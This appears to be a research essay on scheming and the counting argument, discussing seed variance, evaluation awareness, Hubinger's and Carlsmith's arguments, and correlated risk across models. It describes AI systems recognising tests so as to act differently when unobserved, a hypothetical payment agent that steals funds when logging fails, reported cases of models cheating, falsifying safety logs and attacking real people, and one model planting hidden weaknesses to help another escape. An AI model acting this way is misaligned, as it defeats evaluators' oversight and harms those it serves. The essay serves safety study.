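Independence is harder to satisfy because fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share most of their training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between lines joining cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

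The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 runs reached 30%. A researcher who had done only five runs would have had about a 76% chance of seeing none reach 30%, and might have concluded that this recipe never generalizes well.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Except in models near the borderline, changing the fine-tuning seed did not change whether a model was good or bad. Fourteen agreeing copies would put p below 19% for another fine-tuning run of the same model. For a new pretraining run, they are little more informative than a single run, which rules out almost no values of p. In the BERT experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed, so researchers can't assume that varying only one of them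 is enough.

The same formula applies to test inputs. If two runs agree on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some source, they differ on at most about 0.1% of inputs from that source, again at 95% confidence. In a system that handles a million inputs a day, they could still differ on about a thousand of them. The limit doesn't apply to inputs from any other source.

### Unfamiliar inputs and real opportunities

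Researchers usually test generalization by changing the kind of input, for example from photographs to sketches, from short sums to long ones, or from ordinary sentences to sentences with the subject and object swapped. Such inputs can reveal that a run learned the wrong rule, as all three unfamiliar sets of objects did for the weak seeds in the experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues.

For scheming, the important change between testing and deployment is in what the model could achieve by misbehaving. A real opportunity to gain power unobserved may look like routine work, with no strange images or sentences in it. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on testing AI systems for hidden misalignment, argues that evaluators can't fully reproduce such an opportunity. An evaluation of an untrusted model must limit the harm the model can do, while a useful deployment has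 to let it affect the world. A capable model could use this difference to tell the two apart, and it would only need to recognize some of the real situations that are good opportunities.

Suppose a model pays a company's invoices. Policy A always pays the supplier. Policy B does the same except when the bank's reply carries a genuine digital signature and the system that logs the model's actions has failed. Testers won't let an untested model move real money, so they use a simulated bank, and they can't forge the real bank's signature.

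| Situation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Test, logging works | Pays the supplier | Pays the supplier |
| Test, logging has failed | Pays the supplier | Pays the supplier |
| Deployment, logging works | Pays the supplier | Pays the supplier |
| Deployment, logging has failed | Pays the supplier | Sends the money to an account it controls |

A and B agree on every possible test, including tests with broken logs. If logging fails for one payment in 100,000 and the model makes 20,000 payments a day, the policies will differ about once every five days. Even if testers had a perfect copy of the bank, a random sample of 10,000 payments would have a 90% chance of including no logging failures.

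Policy B behaves unacceptably only when the current input could not have appeared in an evaluation, a strategy the post credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The clue that an input is not a test can be much simpler than a signature. If evaluators never include dates a year in the future, for instance, such a date is enough. Comparing a pretend test with a pretend deployment doesn't solve the problem, because both are tests and a capable model could recognize them as such.

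The example shows that tests can't exclude policy B, but not that training would produce it. A policy that depends on such a specific condition may be unlikely to arise by chance. However, a schemer wouldn't need to learn this condition in training, because it could work out from its goal and its knowledge of the world that this was a good moment to act. A comment on the post suggests that training could instead find a set of shallow rules that approximate the strategy without elaborate reasoning.

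### Different goals with the same test results

Carlsmith's possible schemers have goals such as paperclips, staples or happiness, and all of them collect gold coins in training. If ten training runs produced schemers with different goals, their behavior in tests could vary as little as that of ten models with the intended goal, so one would expect low variance in either case.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

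odds of scheming after the tests = odds before × (chance of these results if the runs scheme ÷ chance of these results if they don't).

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at 25%. For simplicity, assume that either all ten runs scheme or none do, and that models that don't scheme always pass. If each schemer has a 1% chance of giving itself away on the tests, all ten pass 90% of the time, and seeing them all pass lowers the probability of scheming only from 25% to 23%. If each has a 20% chance, all ten pass only 11% of the time, and seeing them all pass lowers the probability to about 3.5%. Agreement on good behavior is therefore strong evidence against schemers that often give themselves away, but almost no evidence against those that rarely do.

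How careful a schemer could be depends partly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's account of the report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

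Written reasoning may also understate what models recognize. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six. Noticing a test probably takes much less reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model studied distinguished evaluation from deployment somewhere in its internal layers.

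Recognizing a test matters here only if it changes a model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is very tentative, according to peralice.

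*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in real use. Stating only that the task was an evaluation had no significant effect, but correct and incorrect descriptions of its purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, because the line added for Fable 5.2 also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

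Awareness of being tested also doesn't reliably change a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models in eight experiments and found that only one of 15 correlations between different signs of awareness was significant, so many models may notice tests without acting on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that some may even behave worse because they infer that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

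Bad behavior in a test is still informative. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behavior as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Agreement between training runs on misbehaving in a test is therefore more informative than agreement on behaving well.

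Newer models did better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) faced a similar question about OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in capabilities training to 0.7% at release. Over the same period, the share of attempts in which it reasoned about being graded or overseen fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

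### Tests that could separate the cases

One reply is that better tests could make models with different motives behave differently. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tried this with a version of o3 from late in its training. They fine-tuned two copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it. The copy taught that the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that the grader rewarded honesty.

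The test separates models that follow their developers' intentions from models that try to get a high score from the grader. The two kinds can look the same in ordinary training. But a schemer also wants a high score, as a way to get through training with its goals intact. So the test can't distinguish a schemer from a model that wants reward for its own sake, or a schemer that wants paperclips from one that wants staples.

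Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognize. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes testing a new model by having it respond to real conversations from a recent deployment. This removes many artificial clues, though past conversations may contain few good opportunities for a schemer. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a follow-up to the post on safe tests, proposes asking trusted people, assisted by language models, to tell tests from real deployments. If they can't, a model of about human ability probably can't either. According to the post, sufficiently superhuman systems will probably recognize tests anyway.

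Researchers could also look inside the models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. Doing the same to models from several training runs might reveal differences that don't show up in their ordinary test results.

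Yang and Park showed that internal measurements can reveal differences between seeds that performance doesn't. Before fine-tuning, they used a simple probe of each model's internal representation of the cities to predict which models would generalize. The top tenth by this measure contained 7 of the 15 good runs, while the tenth with the lowest pretraining loss contained only 2. The prediction was still unreliable, since about three quarters of the runs in the top tenth were not good.

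They also trained a poor model to imitate a good one's outputs. The two models' agreement on the most likely next token rose from 81% to about 84%, but the poor model's accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning stayed at 7%. When they instead made its internal representation resemble the good model's, accuracy rose to about 28%. Making the outputs more alike did not transfer the ability that the internal representation supported.

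Finding that two runs differ internally is also not enough to conclude that they have different goals, because internal differences can have little effect on performance. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognize digits. The networks in a pair had the same starting weights but learned two groups of digits in opposite orders before training on all the digits together. In 16 pairs the accuracies ended up almost equal, yet the internal representations still differed measurably. New classifiers trained on the final representations of all 20 pairs performed almost equally well, with an average difference of 0.09 percentage points when they had 500 examples per digit.

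Researchers would need to know which internal differences matter. Yang and Park could check this because they knew the cities' true positions. Supplying the correct map raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying a shuffled map left it at 17%. Researchers have no comparable map of a language model's goals to check against.

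## Whether less variation weakens the underdetermination premise

Larger models vary less from run to run on ordinary text, but this does not show that the training data settles their goals, which would undercut the counting argument's starting premise. This is mainly because the data can be compatible with several outcomes even if the training procedure produces the same one every time. Low variance is still evidence of a strong inductive bias, and it affects how the risk of scheming is spread across several models.

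### The argument and its first step

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If training left a model's goals open, separate runs of the same recipe would produce models with different goals.
2. Runs of larger models differ less than runs of smaller ones.
3. This trend continues up to the most capable models, and it applies to goals as well as to behavior on tests.
4. So training doesn't leave the goals of the most capable models open, and the underdetermination premise is false for them.

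The first step is ambiguous because training can leave a question open in two senses. The data underdetermine a question if functions that fit the training data equally well answer it differently. The training procedure underdetermines it if repeating the procedure with new seeds gives different answers. Even when many functions fit the data and disagree on a question, nearly every run can end up with the same function and so give the same answer.

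Belrose and Pope give an example in which the two senses come far apart. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get most new problems wrong, yet networks trained in this way do generalize to new problems. If each run picked one of the functions at random, two runs would give the same answer to a new problem about once in 19,999 times. Two networks that have both learned to add will agree nearly always. The data excluded only a tiny part of the possibilities, and the procedure did the rest.

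Networks can compute bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded failure on a set of held-out examples. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test examples, where guessing would score 50% and an ordinary run scored 98.5%. Their weights were usually close to those of the good networks, so bad solutions were nearby, but ordinary training didn't end up at them.

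If "open" means underdetermined by the data, step 1 of the argument is false. In Hubinger's example, the networks always sorted shapes by color, even though sorting by outline would have fit the data equally well. If "open" means underdetermined by the procedure, step 1 is true by definition, but step 4 then shows only that the procedure determines the model's goals. The underdetermination premise is about the data, and the same goals would be compatible with good performance in training even if a thousand runs turned out identical.

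Low variance bears on a later step in Carlsmith's strict argument, which goes from "there are more possible schemers" to "expect a schemer". This step assumes that training chooses roughly at random among the high-reward models, and runs that always reach the same result are evidence against that assumption.

High variance wouldn't establish that scheming is likely, either, because different runs could produce models with quite different goals without any of them being a schemer. One model might value gold coins, another shiny objects, and a third reaching the right-hand edge of the screen, where the coins usually are.

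Even if training reliably settles on one answer, that holds only for a particular recipe. In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one reader describes a small network trained on toy data with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. The penalty applied for only about the first 100 steps, but it changed where the network drew the boundary between two classes, and the change lasted at least 5,000 more steps. The reader also points out that all but one in 10^15 random starting points could lead to the same result while a simple change to training still led to a different one. Reaching an outcome that rare takes only about 50 bits of selection, since 2^50 is about 10^15. Developers change their recipes from one model to the next, so agreement between seeds of one recipe may not carry over to later models.

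### A machine that always deals the same card

Suppose one machine always deals the same playing card, and a second machine shuffles a full deck before each deal. For someone who has seen no cards from either machine, the probability that the next card is the ace of spades is 1 in 52 with both. Learning that the first machine always deals the same card doesn't change that probability.

The same holds for training runs. Let q be the share of runs of some recipe that produce a schemer. Nobody knows q, so an observer spreads belief over its possible values, and the average of those values, p, is the observer's probability that the next run will produce a schemer. Then

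p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The left side measures the observer's total uncertainty about the next run. The first term on the right is the run-to-run variance the observer expects, and the second is uncertainty about what the procedure tends to do. If p is 10%, the total is 0.09. If the observer is sure that exactly one run in ten produces a schemer, the whole 0.09 is in the first term. It is all in the second term if the observer is instead sure that every run turns out the same way, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they all produce schemers. Evidence that runs converge moves uncertainty from the first term to the second, but the total stays the same unless the evidence also indicates whether they converge on scheming.

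Less variation between runs would make examining one model more informative. If researchers could reliably read that model's goals, and knew that every run produced the same goals, they would know the other models' goals too. Behavioral tests may not reveal a model's goals, however, because a careful schemer would also pass them.

### From larger models to goals

Step 2 is true of average disagreement on ordinary text, but not of every skill or every kind of fine-tuning. Disagreement also falls slowly as models grow. Even in the Delphi models, where it fell fastest, it was proportional to N^(−0.20), where N is the number of parameters. A tenfold reduction would therefore take 10^(1/0.20), or 100,000, times as many parameters. For the largest Delphi model, which has 9.7 billion parameters, that would mean increasing the count to nearly a quadrillion.

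It is even harder to extend the trend from behavior to goals, as step 3 does. If models become schemers, their goals may converge less across runs than their behavior. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger points out that once a model behaves well for the sake of a later payoff, it performs equally well in training whether it values coins, stamps or paperclips. Gradient descent then puts almost no pressure on the model to change what it values. Two runs that picked up different goals early on could keep them while their behavior became identical. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that a schemer's goal would drift during training, since the reward doesn't hold it in place.

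Belrose and Pope would reject this view of a goal as a separate part that can change while behavior stays fixed. Under what they call goal reductionism, attributing a goal to a model means describing a pattern in its behavior. They compare the opposing view to one the philosopher Jerry Fodor held about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots do equally well where most such dots are flies, and Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two evolution had selected. Belrose and Pope think there is no such fact, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

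Even if goals are patterns of behavior, as reductionism holds, models that behave alike in tests may have different goals. Belrose and Pope hold that two agents with different goals would behave differently in some possible situation, but researchers may not have tested that situation. For a schemer, it would be a real opportunity to gain power. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on predicting what motivates AI systems, similarly argues that models that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated their behavior. Reductionism therefore supports step 3 only if the agreement between runs extends to the situations where different goals would lead to different behavior.

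The counting argument also faces a different problem, which applies equally however much training runs vary. Counting goals is easiest if a model has general planning machinery with a slot that could hold any goal. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce this, because such a design would have to retain information that is useless for the training tasks and give up shortcuts that suit them. Without a slot, it is much less clear what to count as a possible goal.

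### What low variance does show

The best argument that low variance matters starts from the fact that counting requires a measure, a rule for how much weight each possibility gets. The strict counting argument gives possible models equal weight. Belrose and Pope trace this to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favor one. They object that the results depend on how the outcomes are divided. Giving equal weight to each of a die's six faces works well, but giving equal weight to every orientation in three dimensions would predict that dice often land balanced on a corner.

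Agreement between runs is direct evidence against giving equal weight to every function that fits the training data. If fine-tuning had picked at random among all the functions that fit MNLI's training examples, two copies of BERT would have agreed on a third of new examples, since there are three labels, but they agreed on 93%. Equal weights would also imply that larger networks generalize worse, because they can compute more bad functions. Belrose and Pope report, however, that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse when the scaling is adjusted to the width.

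This refutes the simplest form of counting, but that result hardly depends on whether larger networks vary less. Even the small networks whose runs vary most are far from random choice, so a further drop in variance strengthens the refutation only a little.

Defenders of the argument have also moved to a count weighted by simplicity, which Steven Byrnes and others defend in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. Suppose a network's weights take up n bits, and a function fixes k of them and leaves the rest free. Then 2^(n − k) settings of the weights compute that function. A function that fixes ten fewer bits has 1,024 times as many settings, so counting settings strongly favors simple functions. This measure is compatible with good generalization, and also with low variance if one simple function accounts for nearly all the settings.

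Another commenter asks what counting adds once simplicity determines how likely each possibility is. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter when their probabilities are so small. The same issue comes up in the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which predicts a system's motivations from how far each pattern of thought leads to behavior that training rewards and how likely the pattern was to begin with. Schemers and well-intentioned models can tie on the first factor, so the prediction then depends on the second. One comment there therefore calls counting arguments invalid unless they are grounded in what networks tend to learn.

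So the dispute is about which goals training is biased toward. Critics of the counting argument have some evidence that it favors the intended ones. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct this. A huge number of strange policies would also have fit those levels, yet training found the intended one. Byrnes replies that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and that a model capable of scheming could pursue any long-term goal and still do well on every level, so adding varied levels would not rule out unwanted goals the way it did for the coin agent.

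### Counting as an expression of ignorance

Carlsmith doesn't need to claim that training picks at random. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner without knowing which cuisine Bob prefers. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may prefer Mexican food, so one might spread one's guesses evenly over cuisines instead of restaurants. If Mexican and Chinese are the only options, guessing by cuisine gives a 50% chance that he ate Chinese food, and guessing by restaurant gives 91%. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still counts for something, if only because ten restaurants are more likely to include a very good one.

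Suppose someone now learns that Bob eats at the same restaurant every night. They can rule out that he picks at random each evening, but they still don't know what cuisine he eats. Low variance between training runs affects the counting argument in the same way. It rules out one reason for expecting a schemer, which is that runs sample the possibilities evenly, but an observer still doesn't know what kind of model training produces.

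The hazy version depends only on that ignorance. Carlsmith describes it as a move toward agnosticism about what gradient descent favors. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters to him, because it makes scheming a more robust hypothesis than, for example, the hypothesis that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get a raise.

How much low variance should change someone's mind therefore depends on what they already believe about strong biases. In this example, with invented numbers, three observers think that runs are equally likely to scatter or converge, and that half of the runs would produce schemers if they scatter. They disagree about what the runs would converge on. They then learn that the runs converge.

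| Observer's view of a strong bias | Chance of scheming if runs converge | Chance of scheming before learning this | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably favors models without hidden goals | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Could favor either equally | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Probably favors schemers | 80% | 65% | 80% |

The same finding reassures the first observer, worries the third and leaves the second unmoved.

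Belrose and Pope hold a view close to the first observer's. Besides their overfitting objection, they argue that deep learning must favor networks that generalize the way people want, since otherwise it would have no economic value. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their track record argument is stronger than the variance argument because it concerns the direction of the bias. But the evidence that networks don't overfit comes from testing them on new examples, and a competent schemer would do well on those too. People have seen many networks generalize, but they have never observed a capable model's goals. The record is also mixed. The BERT copies agreed almost perfectly on passive sentences and were nearly always wrong, so a strong bias can produce the same mistake in every run.

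Belrose and Pope give two further reasons to think the bias disfavors schemers. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to involve. This reason is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they run the whole network again for each new word and can build a long chain from short steps, though people could then read the plan. The second is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to switch its behavior abruptly on a subtle cue. This applies to some extent, but language models already respond very differently to a sentence when someone inserts "not", so a bias toward smooth functions doesn't stop them from learning sharp distinctions that help in training.

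### Hubinger's two cases

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that training favors scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment, whether or not runs converge. In both cases, he assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. His argument is therefore a good test of how much the case for scheming depends on variance between runs. He distinguishes three kinds of model, using an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible perfectly.

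- Jesus Christ follows it because he already has God's values. A model like this is internally aligned.
- Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to say. A model like this is corrigibly aligned.
- Blaise Pascal follows it to stay out of hell, though he cares about something else. A model like this is deceptively aligned.

In the first case, high path dependence, the kind of model that results depends on the route through training. Early on, a model has only rough goals, or proxies, such as going to the right of the screen because coins are usually there. Hubinger compares the routes to the three kinds of model by how many changes each route requires and how much each change improves performance.

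To produce a Christ, training has to perfect the proxies before the model learns that it is being trained. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely because refining a proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, so much of what gradient descent improves will be the model's knowledge of the world, which includes knowledge of training.

To produce a Luther, training has to replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want. The pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a person. Correcting each error takes more training.

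To produce a Pascal, training only has to make the proxies long-term. A model that wants gold coins forever, and understands how training works, will conclude that it should do what the developers want for now. Making the proxies long-term therefore immediately gives the best performance the model is capable of, and afterward there is little pressure to change them again.

In the second case, low path dependence, training produces whichever model its inductive bias favors, regardless of the path it takes. Hubinger considers biases toward simplicity and speed. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so he compares only the length of the description their goals require. A Christ needs a complete description of what the developers want, and a Luther needs an accurate pointer to it. A Pascal can have the simplest possible long-term goal, and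 the description of that goal gets no longer as the developers' aims become more complicated.

Favoring speed counts against the Pascal, which has to reason from its real goal to the required behavior each time. Hubinger doesn't expect this to be decisive, because he thinks favoring speed makes models generalize badly and developers will therefore avoid it. He takes as evidence that the smallest network that can just fit its training data tends to do worst on new data.

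The two cases lead to opposite predictions about how much goals vary between runs. In the first, each run would keep whatever proxies it happened to pick up, so schemers from different runs would have different goals. In the second, every run would arrive at much the same simple goal. One of his two arguments for scheming therefore predicts convergence.

Hubinger expresses in bits how strongly training might favor schemers. If it favors them by ten bits, or about a thousand to one, a modest change such as combining several models might overcome the bias. If the gap is 10,000 bits, developers would have to rebuild their training methods. He didn't know which is closer to the truth. In the comments, he put the probability that indefinite scaling would eventually produce deceptive alignment at roughly 90% for reinforcement learning in complex environments and 70% for language modeling. He gave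 only about a 30% chance of deceptively aligned language models if GPT-style language modeling turned out to be the first route to transformative AI.

### Objections to both cases

Robert Kirk, in a comment on the talk, disputes the simplicity comparison. To imitate a well-intentioned model, a schemer also needs a full representation of what the developers want and a way to refer to it when planning. An aligned model could use the same reference as its goal, so its goal need not be longer to describe. Kirk also doubts that making a proxy long-term is always a small change. A proxy such as "start wrapping up when the task is nearly over" has no obvious long-term version, and the change helps only if the model can already plan over long periods.

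Carlsmith tries to compare the parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal with the computation it would spend on scheming. He estimates that pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's parameters, so a simpler goal saves at most that share. If a model has 10,000 steps to process an input and uses ten to work out that it should play along, it spends a thousandth of its computation on this, a share a thousand times larger than the maximum saving. The estimate is rough, and he adds that both effects could be too small to matter next to other influences on training. But he concludes that a direct comparison probably favors models that don't scheme.

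He also points out that, in the first case, Hubinger's three kinds of model leave out one that values reward for its own sake. If training favors a quick way to connect the model's behavior to its understanding of training, making it value reward would work at least as well as giving it a long-term goal.

Belrose and Pope also apply their parody to simplicity. A network that gave the same answer to every new input would be simpler than one that generalized, so by this reasoning training should prefer it, but it doesn't. This shows that a simple description of behavior outside training isn't enough to predict what gradient descent finds. Kirk makes a more specific objection, granting that training favors simplicity but denying that schemers are simpler.

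Other critics question whether the conditions for scheming will arise. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, lists four properties a model would need to scheme, beginning with goal-directed behavior, and expects developers to keep training models to follow directions within ethical limits. That argument, like the others in this group, doesn't depend on how much models vary from one training run to the next.

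Evidence about variance could affect Carlsmith's estimate in one way. He thinks scheming is more likely if the route through training matters, because a model might then acquire a schemer's goal early and get stuck with it even though it makes the model slower. Evidence that the route doesn't matter would make him less worried. But he warns against inferring this from similar results across seeds, because whether a new seed changes the result is a separate question from whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model step by step.

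He illustrates the difference with work by Mingard and colleagues, which suggests that gradient descent acts roughly as if it drew random weights repeatedly until some fit the data. In that picture the route is irrelevant, but two draws could still behave differently on new inputs. The variation among BERT copies, which Hubinger used as evidence that the route matters, is compatible with that too. Runs with different seeds could also agree even though the route matters a great deal, if they all learn things in the same order and that order leads them to the same result.

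### How shared outcomes change the risk

Although low variance leaves the probability that a given model schemes unchanged, it matters for the risk from several models together. Suppose developers train ten models separately and each has a 10% chance of being a schemer. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one schemer is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%,

and the chance that all ten are schemers is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the outcomes are perfectly shared, either all ten scheme or none do, and both chances are 10%. The middle row of the table supposes that there is a 50% chance that the outcomes are perfectly shared and a 50% chance that they are independent.

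| Relation between the ten outcomes | At least one schemer | All ten schemers | Average number of schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.00000001% | 1 |
| Half and half | 38% | 5% | 1 |
| Perfectly shared | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The average number of schemers is the same in every row. Which row is most dangerous depends on what a schemer could do. If one schemer could cause irreversible harm alone, independent outcomes are worst, because they make the chance of having at least one schemer more than six times as high. If schemers could succeed only when nearly all the models took part, shared outcomes would be far worse.

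Shared outcomes also weaken safeguards that rely on one model to check another. These arrangements are most dangerous when both models are schemers, which has a 1% chance of happening if outcomes are independent and a 10% chance if they are perfectly shared.

The table counts schemers but doesn't show whether they have the same goals. Ten schemers with ten different goals might have to bargain before they cooperated, or might compete. Carlsmith considers the case in which their goals are similar by default. GPT-6 might then help a later GPT-8 escape, for instance by leaving hidden weaknesses in its code, because it could expect GPT-8 to share its goals. It would not need to protect its own goals from being changed in training, which removes one of the usual objections to scheming as a strategy. He considers this one of the most worrying of the less standard accounts of scheming. He expects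 successive models, and models from rival developers, to have values more like each other's than like a typical human's, though he allows that different training could make their values diverge.

Convergence would help developers detect schemers. If researchers established that one of the ten models was a schemer, the probability for each of the others would stay at 10% under independence but rise to 100% under perfect sharing. Under perfect sharing, a reliable finding that one model was not a schemer would also clear the rest. Developers could then concentrate on examining one model thoroughly.

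However, less variation would make scheming harder to fix. If a developer caught a schemer and retrained with a new seed, the chance of getting a model that doesn't scheme would be 90% if outcomes are independent. If outcomes are perfectly shared, the chance would be zero, and the developer would have to change the data or the recipe. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* makes a related point about developers copying each other's recipes. If small differences in training have little effect, a recipe that works for one developer should work for another who copies it loosely. If they have large effects, developers may have to match each other's procedures very closely to get the same result.

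All of these figures concern separately trained models. A company usually runs many copies of one trained model, all with the same weights. If that model is a schemer, so are all its copies, however much another training run would have differed.
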